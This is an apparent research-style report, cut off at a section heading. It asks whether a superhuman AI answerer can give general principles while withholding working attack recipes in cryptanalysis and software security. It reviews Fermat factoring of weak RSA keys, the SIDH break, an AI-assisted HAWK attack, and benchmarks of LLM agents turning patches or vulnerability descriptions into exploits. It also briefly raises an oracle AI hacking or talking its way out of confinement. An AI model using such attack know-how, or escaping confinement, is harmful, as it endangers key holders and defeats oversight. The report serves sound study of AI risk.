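# Fields where a general insight is itself an executable method, and what a superhuman answerer could withhold in them

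## What it means for an idea to be a method

One proposed safety rule for an AI system that answers questions better than any human expert is that it may explain general principles but must withhold working recipes. A chemistry student could learn from it why some compounds explode, but not how to make one. The rule is appealing because it would preserve much of what an answer teaches while removing much of its danger. But it assumes that turning an explanation into instructions takes considerable work, and in some fields it takes little. A mathematician who sees in one sentence why a certain code is weak may need only an afternoon and a laptop to read messages written in it, so a system that gives that sentence but withholds the instructions holds back very little. What could a superhuman system usefully withhold in such a field, and what could it still say?

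The AI literature calls a system of this kind an oracle. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, defined an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They saw no strong reason to treat human intelligence as an upper limit for machines, and they examined the oracle as one way to limit what a superintelligent system with flawed goals could do. They concluded that even an oracle is hard to control. Here, "answerer" means an AI system that only answers questions and does so better than any human expert.

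The rule is older than the systems it now covers. In 2011 two laboratories submitted papers on strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. About three months later, in March 2012, NSABB (2012) unanimously recommended full communication of one revised manuscript. It also voted 12 to 6 to support releasing the other's data, methods and conclusions after further scientific review and revision.

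AI companies now train their products to follow a version of the same rule. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to answer some restricted requests with high-level, non-operational guidance. For example, it answers a question about car thieves' tactics with a broad overview of commonly known methods.

High-level answers can still be unsafe, though. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, gave 20 language models requests that had both innocent and harmful uses, then sorted the replies by form. An automated grader judged 58.14% of the high-level answers unsafe, compared with 52.06% of the direct ones and 18.65% of those that turned the request into a safer task and answered it concretely. Uppaal and colleagues suggest that an abstract answer can still expose a useful mechanism or a weak point. In the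 same tests, models stayed safe less consistently when asked to explain something than when asked to lay out a plan or procedure.

The comparison is rough. One language model wrote the requests, another graded the replies, and how general to be was left to each tested model, so the riskiest requests may have drawn the most general answers. The figures therefore do not show that vagueness makes an answer worse, but they are evidence against the hope that leaving out the steps is enough.

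### Ideas, data and recipes

In this report, a principle is a general statement of why something works, without step-by-step instructions. A recipe is instructions complete enough for a competent person or a computer to carry out. The gap between them varies greatly by subject. An executable insight is a principle that a competent reader can turn into a recipe with little further work, materials or skill.

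Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He separated hazards by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without a detailed specification. His example is the idea of using a fission reaction to create a bomb, which may be "all the guidance a suitably prepared developer requires". Because a hazard is a risk, an idea can be one before it has hurt anybody. The person in danger also need not be the one who learns the idea. Convergence Analysis, a research group, stressed both points in its summary of the concept because readers often take "information hazard" to mean knowledge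 that harms the person who has it.

The size of an idea hazard depends on whether the person or group that hears the idea is "suitably prepared". A state with physicists, factories and a large budget may be suitably prepared to use the fission idea, while a private reader is not. But nearly every competent reader is already prepared to use an executable insight.

Bostrom's distinction between ideas and data does not quite match the one between principle and recipe. A pathogen's genetic sequence is data in his sense, but it contains no laboratory instructions and so falls well short of a recipe. He sorted information by its form, whereas the rule for an answerer depends on how much work the information leaves to the reader. He also named an attention hazard, the risk of drawing attention to a potent idea, even one already in print. Someone who wants to do harm has many avenues to search, and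 a principle can shorten that search even if it includes no steps.

### Fermat's way to factor 5959

Arithmetic has a harmless example of an executable insight that a reader can check by hand. Factoring a number means finding smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it. Multiplying 59 by 101 takes a few seconds, but recovering 59 and 101 from 5959 takes longer. The method taught in school is to try dividing by 3, 5, 7 and so on until one divides evenly. In a letter of 1643, the French mathematician Pierre de Fermat described another method, based on the insight that a product of two nearby odd numbers is the difference of two squares, the larger of which is just above the product.

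To see why, call the two odd numbers c and d, with d the larger, and call their product N. Let a be the point midway between them and b the distance from that midpoint to either one. Both a and b are whole numbers, because the sum and the difference of two odd numbers are even. Then c is a − b and d is a + b, so

N = (a − b)(a + b) = a² − b².

Rearranging this gives a² − N = b², so anyone can test a guess for a by squaring it, subtracting N, and checking whether the result is a perfect square. If c and d are close together, their midpoint is only slightly above the square root of N, so the search should start there and go up by one each time.

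The square root of 5959 is about 77.2, so the first guess is 78.

- 78² − 5959 = 6084 − 5959 = 125, which is not a square.
- 79² − 5959 = 6241 − 5959 = 282, which is not a square.
- 80² − 5959 = 6400 − 5959 = 441, which is 21².

So a is 80 and b is 21, and the factors are 80 − 21 = 59 and 80 + 21 = 101. A program for this takes about half a dozen lines, and a reader who has understood the sentence can write it unaided. The reader did have to see that guessing upward from the square root would work, but that took a minute's thought and no further information.

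Fermat's insight is a complete method, but it works well only when the two factors are close together. The number of guesses is roughly the distance from the square root of N up to the midpoint a, which for 5959 is 80 − 77.2, or just under three. The number 5961 is only two greater, but its factors are 3 and 1987. Their midpoint is 995, so a search that starts at 78 needs 918 guesses, while ordinary division finds the 3 almost at once.

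### Four barriers between principle and act

The sentence "a fission chain reaction can make a bomb" is about as short as Fermat's and just as true, but someone who knows it still has almost all the work of making a bomb left to do.

Four barriers can stand between knowing a principle and acting on it, and this reference uses them to assess every field it covers. The list is specific to this reference and is not standard in the literature.

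The first barrier is materials and equipment. A principle is of little use to someone who cannot get the substance or machine it requires. The second is tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. Reading a surgery manual, for example, is not enough to make someone a surgeon. The third is facts about the particular target, such as which version of a program a company runs or whether a given lock has the weakness in question. The last is computation or engineering. A clear method may still need more computing time than anyone has, or months of design and testing before it works.

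None of these obstacles applies to 5959. Factoring it takes only a pencil, school arithmetic and three subtractions, and the target is the number itself. A reader of the fission sentence still needs materials, skill and engineering.

An answerer would lower some of these barriers more than others. It provides only information, so it cannot supply a rare metal, and it can teach practised skill only in part. But when the engineering consists of writing software, it can supply the finished product, because that product is text. A rule that stops it from writing the program is therefore a real obstacle if the program is hard to write, but almost no obstacle if the reader could write it from the principle in an hour.

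### Ciphers, keys and software flaws

A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with a secret key can unscramble it. Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break ciphers and related schemes, such as digital signatures, which show who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. With an ordinary cipher, the sender and receiver must agree on a key beforehand. In public-key cryptography, each user instead has a linked pair of keys, and publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the private key can unscramble it. This is secure only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one.

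RSA, a widely used public-key scheme, relies on the difficulty of factoring. Its public key contains a very large number that is the product of two primes. Anyone who finds the primes can efficiently compute the private key, as Böck noted in *Fermat Factorization in the Wild* (2023). Fermat's insight can therefore be used to break RSA when the primes are close together. Sound software picks them independently and at random. At a common key size of 2048 bits, or about 617 decimal digits, the chance that two such primes are close enough is less than 1 in 2⁵⁰⁰.

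The security researcher Hanno Böck reports on his web page *Fermat Attack on RSA* that he ran Fermat's method over large collections of public keys and was able to factor a small number of them. Those keys came from Canon and Fujifilm printers, which shared a flawed cryptographic component made by the company Rambus. In his tests, 100 guesses were enough to reliably factor a 2048-bit number whose primes differed by as much as 2⁵¹⁷, and when the difference was below 2⁵¹⁴, the first guess nearly always succeeded. These limits follow from the algebra above. For close factors, the number of guesses is about (d − c)² divided by 8√N, so if N is near 2²⁰⁴⁸, a hundred guesses cover a difference of just under 2⁵¹⁷. Two primes can therefore differ by a number more than 150 digits long and still be close enough for the method to work.

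In software security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can turn against its users, here the faulty generation of keys. An exploit is a working way to use the flaw, here Fermat's search. A patch is the change that removes the flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2022-26320* (2022), an entry in a public catalogue of such flaws, lists versions of the Rambus component before 10.4.0 as affected. Keys that a printer had already made stayed weak after a software update, so Böck advised owners to update their devices and then generate new keys. He also gave his exploit code to certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for public keys on the web, and some of them added a check that rejects weak keys.

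Of the four barriers, only a missing fact about the target had stood in the way. Nobody had reported that certain printers made keys of the vulnerable kind. The principle had been public since 1643, and the calculation was trivial on an ordinary computer. Böck thinks the problem went unnoticed because the weak certificates he found all dated from 2020 or later. Once he looked, the barrier was low because public keys are open to inspection by design.

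### Why answers matter when the answerer never acts

An answerer does nothing with the printers itself, but its reader might. Bostrom warned that a superintelligence that human gatekeepers confined to a text interface might hack or talk its way out, and much work on oracles concerns that danger. The rule about principles and recipes deals with the simpler danger that a person or another program will carry out a correct answer. This danger remains even if the answerer is honest, obedient and securely confined. How much harm can follow depends on the barriers the answer does not remove.

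Superhuman ability makes the problem worse because current rules rely on what the public already knows. An overview of car theft reveals little if the methods are common knowledge, but a superhuman answerer might know general principles that nobody else does. Suppose it found a fast way for ordinary computers to factor RSA numbers whose primes are random and far apart, and the idea, like Fermat's, fit in a sentence. Nobody has published such a method, and there may be none. If there were, that sentence would count as a general principle under the rule, yet it would endanger correctly made RSA keys everywhere. The people who maintain the systems that use those keys would urgently need to know it.

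Some hold that in mathematics, code-breaking and software security the principle is itself the method, so an answerer that explains the principle has already handed over the method. Others reply that a gap remains even in these fields, because the insight does not supply the computing power, engineering and facts about the target that a working attack requires. A third group would publish such findings, after a delay for repairs if necessary, because defenders cannot fix a weakness they have not heard of.

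## The view that principle and recipe coincide in mathematics, code-breaking and software security

A cipher and an attack on it are both procedures made entirely of symbols, so an attacker needs no materials or manual skill. Someone who understands exactly why a cipher or a program fails can write down the steps that make it fail, or ask a coding tool to write them. If that is right, an answerer would have to withhold the weakness itself to protect anyone.

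People who come close to stating this view have usually defended a narrower one. In 2000 a US judge barred several people from posting DeCSS, a program that unscrambles DVDs. David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, responded with a web page, *Gallery of CSS Descramblers*, showing the same algorithm in forms ranging from working code to plain English. He argued that no court could sensibly ban some of these and allow the rest. His examples are good evidence that a full description of an algorithm is as useful as a program. But a full description is already a recipe, and Touretzky did not claim that a one-sentence account of why the DVD cipher was weak would be as useful.

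Bostrom's remark about the fission bomb concerns a single idea, but he limited it to "suitably prepared" developers and was writing about bombs, not theorems. Such statements at most imply the broader claim that no useful line separates principle from recipe anywhere in these three fields. The case for that claim rests mainly on examples and is strongest in mathematics.

### Proofs that contain procedures

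A constructive proof shows that something exists by producing it or by giving a procedure that would produce it. Other existence proofs show only that a contradiction would follow if the thing did not exist, without giving a way to find it.

Euclid's *Elements*, written around 300 BC, contains a constructive proof that any two whole numbers have a greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides both. Call the numbers a and b, with a the larger, and let r be the remainder on dividing a by b. Any number that divides both a and b also divides r, and any number that divides both b and r also divides a, so the pairs (a, b) and (b, r) have the same common divisors. The numbers in the second pair are smaller, so repeating the step eventually gives a remainder of zero, and the divisor in that last step is the greatest common divisor.

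That paragraph proves that the divisor always exists. It is also a program, because a programmer can turn it into code almost sentence by sentence. A faulty key generator might reuse 59, a factor of the earlier key 5959, in a second key, 6667.

- 6667 divided by 5959 leaves 708.
- 5959 divided by 708 leaves 295.
- 708 divided by 295 leaves 118.
- 295 divided by 118 leaves 59.
- 118 divided by 59 leaves 0.

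The shared factor is 59, and dividing each key by it gives the other factors, 101 and 113. Unlike Fermat's search, Euclid's method works however far apart the two primes in a key are, and it stays fast for numbers hundreds of digits long. In 2012 two research groups found that many public keys on the internet shared a prime with another key, and so could be factored this way.

The American logicians Haskell Curry, from the 1930s, and William Howard, in a 1969 manuscript, noticed that the rules for building constructive proofs have the same form as the rules for building programs. Under this Curry-Howard correspondence, a statement corresponds to a data type, which describes what a program takes in or gives out, and a proof of the statement corresponds to a program of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of each. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that converts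 any proof of A into a proof of B. A constructive proof of "every two numbers have a greatest common divisor" is a function that takes two numbers and returns their greatest common divisor, with evidence that it is the greatest. Proof assistants such as Rocq, formerly named Coq, can extract a runnable program from such a proof.

In a constructive proof, the principle cannot be separated from the recipe, so the rule that distinguishes them does not help. If an answerer found a constructive proof that RSA numbers are easy to factor, anyone who had the complete proof would also have a method for factoring them.

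However, the correspondence applies only to complete proofs, whereas a principle is usually a sentence or a sketch that the reader must fill in. Euclid's idea is easy to fill in, but many ideas are not. The correspondence also does not cover non-constructive proofs, and some of the simplest facts in cryptography have only those, or have constructive ones that are useless in practice. For example, a hash function condenses a file of any length into a short fingerprint, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. There are more possible files than fingerprints, so at least two files must share one, but nobody has published such a pair for SHA-256. A constructive proof is to fingerprint 2²⁵⁶ + 1 different files and compare the results, but no computer could ever finish this.

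### Kani's theorem and the SIDH key exchange

The best-known case in code-breaking of a theorem that became an attack is the break of SIDH (supersingular isogeny Diffie-Hellman) in July 2022. SIDH let two strangers agree on a secret key over a public channel. Its inventors had proposed it in 2011 to replace methods that a large quantum computer would break. SIKE, an encryption scheme built on SIDH, had just reached the fourth round of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition to select such replacements.

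SIDH uses elliptic curves, which are the solution sets of certain cubic equations, and isogenies, which are maps between these curves that respect their arithmetic. Both parties start from the same public curve. Each follows a secret chain of isogenies and publishes the curve it reaches. Recovering the chain from the starting and final curves alone still looks hard. But each party must also publish where its chain sends certain points of the starting curve, because the other party needs that information to complete the exchange.

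In 1997 the mathematician Ernst Kani published a theorem about maps that start from a pair of elliptic curves. Such a map usually leads to a more complicated kind of surface, but the theorem gives the exact condition under which it leads to another pair of elliptic curves. He was counting curves, and his paper had nothing to do with cryptography.

Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru (2022), in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, used the theorem to check guesses. The attacker guesses a short piece of the secret chain and uses the published points to build a map of Kani's kind. The map leads to a pair of elliptic curves if the guess is right, and almost never does otherwise. The attacker can therefore recover the secret one piece at a time.

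Their first program took about 62 minutes on a single processor core to break SIKE at its lowest proposed security level, and less than 21 hours at its highest. A later version cut the 62 minutes to about ten. David Jao, a co-inventor of SIDH, told the news site Ars Technica that in a sense the attack needed no new mathematics and that someone could have noticed it at any time.

The SIDH case supports the view that principle and recipe coincide. Materials and equipment were not a barrier, and the central idea fits in a sentence: Kani's condition can be used to check whether a guess about a SIDH secret is correct. Within weeks, other mathematicians had extended the attack to versions of SIDH that the first paper did not fully cover, and volunteers had rewritten the program in free software. But they had Castryck and Decru's code as well as the idea, so their speed does not show how far they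 would have got with the idea alone.

Whether an insight is executable also depends on which statement counts as the insight. Kani's theorem was in print for 25 years, and SIDH was a public target for 11 of them, before anyone published an attack. The theorem was the most general statement involved, but it was harmless on its own. The executable part was the observation that connected it to SIDH.

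### The symmetry in HAWK

An AI system made a similar connection in 2026. HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. In May, after 18 months of evaluation, it became one of nine schemes to reach the third round of a later competition, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). Less than eleven weeks afterwards, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that the company's researchers had developed a much faster attack on HAWK with an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview.

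HAWK's secret key is a set of short steps that can be combined to reach every point of a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The public key gives the lengths of those steps and the angles between them, but not their directions. An attacker who finds any set of steps with the same lengths and angles can forge signatures. The best attacks all depend on finding very short steps in some lattice, and the computation this requires grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

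Part of the new attack was already public. In *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key* (2025), Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that an attacker who knew a nontrivial automorphism of the lattice could halve HAWK's security bits. An automorphism is a symmetry that maps the lattice onto itself, and a nontrivial one is any beyond the few that everyone already knew. Each security bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving the number of bits reduces the work to its square root. Whether anyone could find such a symmetry in practice remained an open question.

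Mythos Preview found a way. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, start from the numbers HAWK uses for its coordinates, which are combinations of powers of a single number ζ (zeta). Replacing ζ with −ζ everywhere preserves the rules of this arithmetic. Earlier attacks on this family of problems used another replacement of this type, complex conjugation, but Straznickas and Weis knew of none that used this one.

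Write B for the secret key and τ(B) for the copy of it in which −ζ replaces ζ. The attack looks for the matrix

V = B⁻¹ τ(B),

which measures how the two differ. V depends on the secret, so an attacker cannot compute it directly. But it satisfies two sets of linear equations whose coefficients anyone can work out from the public key. The whole-number solutions of those equations form a new lattice with half as many dimensions as the original, and V is one of its shortest steps. Once the attacker has V, the method of van Gent and Pulles recovers a working key.

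For HAWK-512, one of the two versions meant for real use, the designers had estimated that the hardest part of an attack would be a search in 452 dimensions. Straznickas and Weis proved that searches in 257 dimensions are enough. By their figures, this reduces the work of recovering a HAWK-512 key from 2¹⁵⁰ elementary computer operations to at most 2¹⁰⁸, and of recovering a HAWK-1024 key from 2²⁸⁸ to at most 2¹⁸². A less rigorous estimate in the same paper puts the new figures at about 2⁸¹ and 2¹⁴⁷, close to the halving of key strength that Anthropic announced.

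HAWK-256 is a smaller version that the designers published as a challenge to attackers. Anthropic estimated that the attack reduced the expected work of breaking it from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The paper's table gives 2⁶² as the earlier figure, and a second measure, which counts logic gates, gives 2⁷⁴ before the attack and 2⁵² after it. Straznickas and Weis recovered the secret keys for two HAWK-256 public keys, each within a few hours on one server with 96 processor cores, and every attempt succeeded. They did not try HAWK-512. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) records that HAWK left the NIST competition on 29 July 2026, the day after the announcement.

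Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, and one dropped the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to make it work. Straznickas and Weis state that AI assisted most of the mathematical discoveries, while the human authors mainly directed, organised and verified the work.

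The 60 hours include the search for the idea, so they are only an upper limit on the time it took to turn the idea into an attack. Most of the parts had already been published, including the method of van Gent and Pulles and fast programs for searching lattices. The missing part was that swapping ζ for −ζ leads to a lattice half the size. A specialist who was told this would probably have needed days or weeks, rather than years, to write a working program, so an answerer that withheld only the program would have withheld little. This estimate is based on the structure of the attack, and nobody has tested it.

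The insight is also narrow. The attack does not carry over to Falcon, a related signature scheme, and *Beyond LWE* (2026) notes that it exploits the extra algebraic structure of HAWK's lattices and does not affect the general problem of comparing lattices. The attack on HAWK-512 still requires far too much computation to be practical, as does the improved attack that Mythos Preview found in the same project on a shortened version of the AES cipher.

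### What happens when a correct explanation scores nothing

SIDH and HAWK are famous because the insight led to a break, so a test of many schemes gives a better idea of how often knowing a weakness is enough to break a scheme. For *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), Fluri, Shafran and colleagues assembled 191 cryptographic schemes, most of them from four NIST competitions, and asked five language models to break them. Three of the eight authors work at Anthropic, which also made three of the models.

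In each task the model gets the scheme's source code and documentation. It can send requests to a separate program that holds the secret keys, but it cannot see the keys. To score, it must submit a script that breaks the scheme without help, against keys it has not seen before. When the attack amounts to guessing between two possibilities, the script has to win at least 17 rounds out of 20, which would happen by chance about once in 800 attempts. A correct explanation without working code scores nothing, so the scores leave out cases where a model had the insight but failed to use it. The models' transcripts show how often that happened.

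Of the 191 schemes, 49 already had a known practical attack. Given two hours and two attempts per scheme, GLM-5.2 broke 32 of them, Claude Opus 4.8 broke 36, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 each broke 37, and Claude Mythos 5 broke 42. About 78% of each model's successes exploited a flaw in the design, and the rest exploited bugs in the accompanying sample code.

The other 142 schemes had almost no practical attacks on record. The five models together broke 14 of them at full strength, but 10 of those successes depended on coding bugs and two on gaps in the written specification. The remaining two schemes, SpoC and KINDI, had real design flaws, and Fluri and colleagues believe nobody had reported either flaw before.

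An attack on SpoC, a cipher for small devices, is a good example of an executable insight. One version of SpoC skips a scrambling step when the message is empty. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found this, and each then needed only two requests to recover the full 128-bit key. Earlier published attacks worked only on weakened versions of the cipher or required far more data.

KINDI is an encryption scheme whose designers left out a standard safety check to save time and published a proof that the scheme was secure without the check. The proof relied on the claim that only one scrambled message could lead to any given key. Mythos 5 found that this claim was false, because slightly altered messages could lead to the same key. The error showed almost exactly where to attack, and Mythos 5 used it to recover the secret.

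On many other schemes the insight was not enough. Fluri and colleagues found that on most of the tasks the models failed, the models had located the right weakness, and often named the right attack, before running out of time. To test this, the researchers gave three models a published account of the attack on each of the 49 schemes. Opus 4.8's score rose from 36 to 45, because the account steered it towards easier targets. Sonnet 5 gained only three schemes and Mythos 5 only two. These gains are rough estimates at best, because the models never opened the account on nearly half of the tasks they solved with it available. Fluri and colleagues nevertheless concluded that on these schemes "the binding constraint is implementing the attack rather than knowing it".

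This is evidence against the view that knowing an attack is the same as having one, but the experiment also shows that the difference can be small. When Mythos 5 had 16 hours instead of two, it broke 47 of the 49 schemes. One of them was SIKE, which it broke with Castryck and Decru's attack after 8.9 hours. No model had managed this in two hours, even when given the paper. An answerer that explained the SIDH attack but refused to write the program would have withheld less than a day's work for another AI system, and its refusal would not have stopped readers from getting the program from that system.

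Some of these results may reflect memorisation rather than discovery, because the attacks on the 49 schemes are public and the models may have seen them in training. In one transcript, Mythos 5 wrote that known attacks existed but that it had to work from first principles. As a check, Fluri and colleagues included AIMer, a Korean signature scheme whose best attack appeared in May 2026, after the models' training data ended. They tested six models on its central component and varied the amount of data each could collect. Four succeeded when data was fairly plentiful, using simpler methods than the published one. None rediscovered the published method, so none succeeded with the two smallest amounts of data, where only that method works.

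The scores are therefore uncertain evidence of how well the models discover attacks. They are better evidence of how hard it is to turn a known attack into code, because a model that remembers the idea of an attack still has to write working code.

### From a description or a patch to an exploit

Software security offers more direct measurements of how much work it takes to turn an insight into an attack, because defenders constantly publish hints. A patch shows where a flaw was, and the flaw's entry in the public catalogue describes it in a few sentences, usually without instructions for exploiting it. Anyone can read this information while people who have not installed the patch are still exposed.

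In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), David Brumley and colleagues presented a tool that automatically compared the old and repaired versions of a program and worked out an input that would trigger the flaw in the old one. It succeeded on five Microsoft programs, usually within minutes. They warned that the method might not work in every case, and five programs are too few to estimate a success rate.

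In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Richard Fang and colleagues (2024) tested how much a written description of a software flaw helps an AI agent exploit it. They gave GPT-4 the ability to run commands and act on the results, then tested it on 15 known flaws. With the catalogue description of each flaw, the agent exploited 13, at an estimated cost of $8.80 each. Without the descriptions, it exploited one. GPT-3.5, the open-source models and the automated scanners they tried exploited none, a contrast that *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes as a qualitative shift. The sample was small, but the difference between 13 and one is too large to be an accident, and it shows that most of what the agent lacked was the information in a few sentences.

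Later studies used many more flaws. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) introduced CVE-GENIE, a group of agents that starts from a catalogue entry, rebuilds the faulty software and tries to exploit it. *FORGE* (2026), a paper on a similar system, reports that CVE-GENIE succeeded on 51% of 841 flaws at $2.77 per flaw. CVE-GENIE failed to set up the software in 110 cases and reached its time or cost limit in another 198. A reader who already had the software running would not face the setup problem, so the 51% figure may understate the danger to a real system.

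Success varies widely with the kind of software. *FORGE* also cites a system that reproduced 77% of a selected set of flaws in JavaScript packages, and a test on 40 critical flaws in web applications in which the best result was 13%. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) compared 20 agents and then ran the best three on 80 flaws in web software. The agents did well on flaws in simple code libraries but consistently failed when the target was a service with several connected parts and a login, where understanding the flaw was not enough to reproduce it. They also did badly when they were given incomplete information.

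The most detailed of these studies, *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested an agent on 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on everything from cloud servers to phones. The flaws came from a Google programme that pays researchers to demonstrate working attacks, so each had already been exploited. The agent received the patch for each flaw and a copy of the kernel from just before the repair, and had no internet access. It used GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which newer models have since overtaken.

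The agent triggered 56 of the 100 flaws in a single run and 64 after repeated runs. A run took 19 minutes and cost about $4 on average, including failures. Memory of published exploits does not seem to explain much of this success. The agent triggered 34 of the 58 flaws that developers had repaired before the model's training data ended and 22 of the 42 repaired afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. It did much worse on race conditions, flaws that appear only when two operations happen in a particular order, triggering 7 of 24 compared with 49 of the other 76 flaws.

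"Triggered" here means that the agent crashed the kernel. An attacker must do more to take control of the machine, so these figures are not success rates for finished attacks.

Pu and colleagues also sorted the cases by the developers' note on each patch, which comes close to testing the answerer's rule. In eight notes, the developers gave concrete steps for triggering the flaw, and the agent succeeded on six of those cases. In another 79, they acknowledged a problem but gave no steps, and the agent succeeded on 44. In the remaining 13, they did not mention a problem that anyone could trigger, and the agent succeeded on six. The group with steps is too small for a firm comparison, but the agent succeeded on more than half of the cases without them, which suggests that leaving the steps out gave limited protection.

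However, the agent had the patch in every case, and a patch identifies the exact lines of code at fault. In Bostrom's terms, that is data more than an idea. The study shows how little work it takes to cause a crash once the precise location of the fault is known, but a general statement such as "this part of the kernel handles memory carelessly" would have given the agent much less information.

### How specific the insight has to be

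The other evidence has the same problem. The agents that attacked software began with a patch or a description of one flaw, and the models in CryptanalysisBench had the full source code of one scheme. Their results show that a specific finding is often easy to use, but the same may not be true of a general principle.

HAWK is an unusually clear comparison because the general principle was published before the specific finding. From 2025, anyone could read in van Gent and Pulles that a hidden symmetry would halve the scheme's strength. Lattice experts were the readers best equipped to use this, and NIST was asking for more analysis of HAWK, yet the scheme still advanced to the third round. The experts had the principle but did not know which symmetry to use or how to reach it from HAWK's public key. In this case there was a line between the general insight and the particular one, and it came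 some way before anyone wrote code.

A supporter of the no-line view can reply that a superhuman answerer would know the missing fact, and that it could not properly explain why HAWK is weak without naming the symmetry. The more complete the explanation, the closer it would come to giving the attack. This reply seems right for questions about why one particular scheme or program fails, and a rule that permits full explanations would be a poor safeguard there.

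But many questions in these fields are more general. An answerer could explain why extra structure in a lattice can help an attacker, or why memory errors are dangerous, without giving a competent reader an attack. The cases of SIDH, HAWK and SpoC show that some insights are executable. They cannot show that all are, partly because nobody records the promising insights that led nowhere. The one-sentence proof that two files must share a SHA-256 fingerprint is a counterexample, because it is well known in the field but gives no practical way to find the files.

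## The view that a gap remains even in these fields

Some two files of at most 33 bytes each must share a SHA-256 fingerprint, so there is a short program that contains both files and prints them. SHA-256 is secure even though this program exists, because nobody knows which program it is. The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway discussed this oddity in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (2006).

The case for a gap between principle and recipe is that even where everything consists of symbols, a true and complete account can leave its reader unable to act. A proof that a method exists may not supply the method, or the method may take far longer than the age of the universe to run. An attack may need data that no target would hand over. In software, someone who understands a flaw may still lack the skill to exploit it on a real machine. If such gaps are common, an answerer could explain much about why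 systems are weak without enabling anyone to attack them.

### The Robertson-Seymour theorem

The best-known proof that shows a method exists but doesn't supply it is about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A minor of a graph is what remains after deleting points or lines, or shrinking a line until its two ends merge.

Some properties pass from a graph to all its minors. One is planarity, which means that the graph can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. In 1937 Klaus Wagner proved that a graph is planar exactly when it has neither of two small graphs as a minor. The first is five points all joined to each other, and the second is two groups of three points, with every point in one group joined to every point in the other. Checking for these two minors is therefore a complete test of planarity.

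In a series of papers that began in 1983, Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved that every property of this kind has a finite list of forbidden minors. They also proved that checking for any one forbidden minor is fast, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than the cube of the number of points. Every such property therefore has a fast test.

But the proof shows only that an infinite list would lead to a contradiction, and does not produce the finite one. Some graphs, if built out of string, can be arranged in space so that no loop is knotted, and their minors share this property. In 1988 Michael Fellows and Michael Langston pointed out that a fast test for the property must exist, although nobody then knew any test at all. By 2014 mathematicians had found more than 200 of the forbidden graphs and could not tell how many were missing. Fellows and Langston also proved that no general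 procedure can work out such a list from a program that recognises the property.

A result like this about factoring would fit the proposed rule well. The answerer could prove that a fast way to break RSA exists, and the proof would not help anyone break a key. Many people would probably start looking for the method, but they would still have to find it themselves.

But such proofs are rare in cryptanalysis, where papers normally present an attack. For factoring, even a bare proof that a method exists would supply one, in a sense that the mathematician Leonid Levin described in 1973.

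### Levin's universal search

Levin's search works on any problem whose answers are easy to check. Factoring is one, because anybody can multiply two proposed factors and compare the result with the key N. The search has three steps.

1. List every possible program, shortest first.
2. Run them all side by side, and give a program that is ℓ bits long roughly one step in every 2^ℓ.
3. Whenever a program prints two numbers greater than 1, multiply them, and stop if the product is N.

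Suppose a program of ℓ bits factors N in T steps. The search will have run that program for T steps after about 2^ℓ × T steps in total, so it finishes by then, not counting the time spent checking answers. The factor 2^ℓ is the same for every N, so apart from checking, the search takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed by the fastest factoring program that exists, even if nobody has discovered it.

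The same argument bears on the open question of whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that some program solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems whose proposed answers a program can check in polynomial time. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, but nobody has published an accepted proof. If they are the same, Levin's search finds an answer to any NP problem in polynomial time whenever one exists. Recovering a cipher's key from a few known messages is an NP problem. So if P = NP, Levin's search, published in 1973, is already a polynomial-time attack on nearly every cipher in use.

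Levin's search has harmed nobody because of the factor 2^ℓ, where ℓ is a program's length in bits. A program for Fermat's search takes at least about 125 characters, or 1,000 bits, so Levin's search would spend only one step in every 2¹⁰⁰⁰ on it. A computer that had taken a billion billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 2¹¹⁸ steps. It would not have factored 5959 by Fermat's method, though a shorter and cruder program might have done so.

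A competent programmer could write Levin's search in an afternoon. It is explicit, correct and complete by the usual tests, but no computer can carry it out on a problem that matters.

### Galactic algorithms

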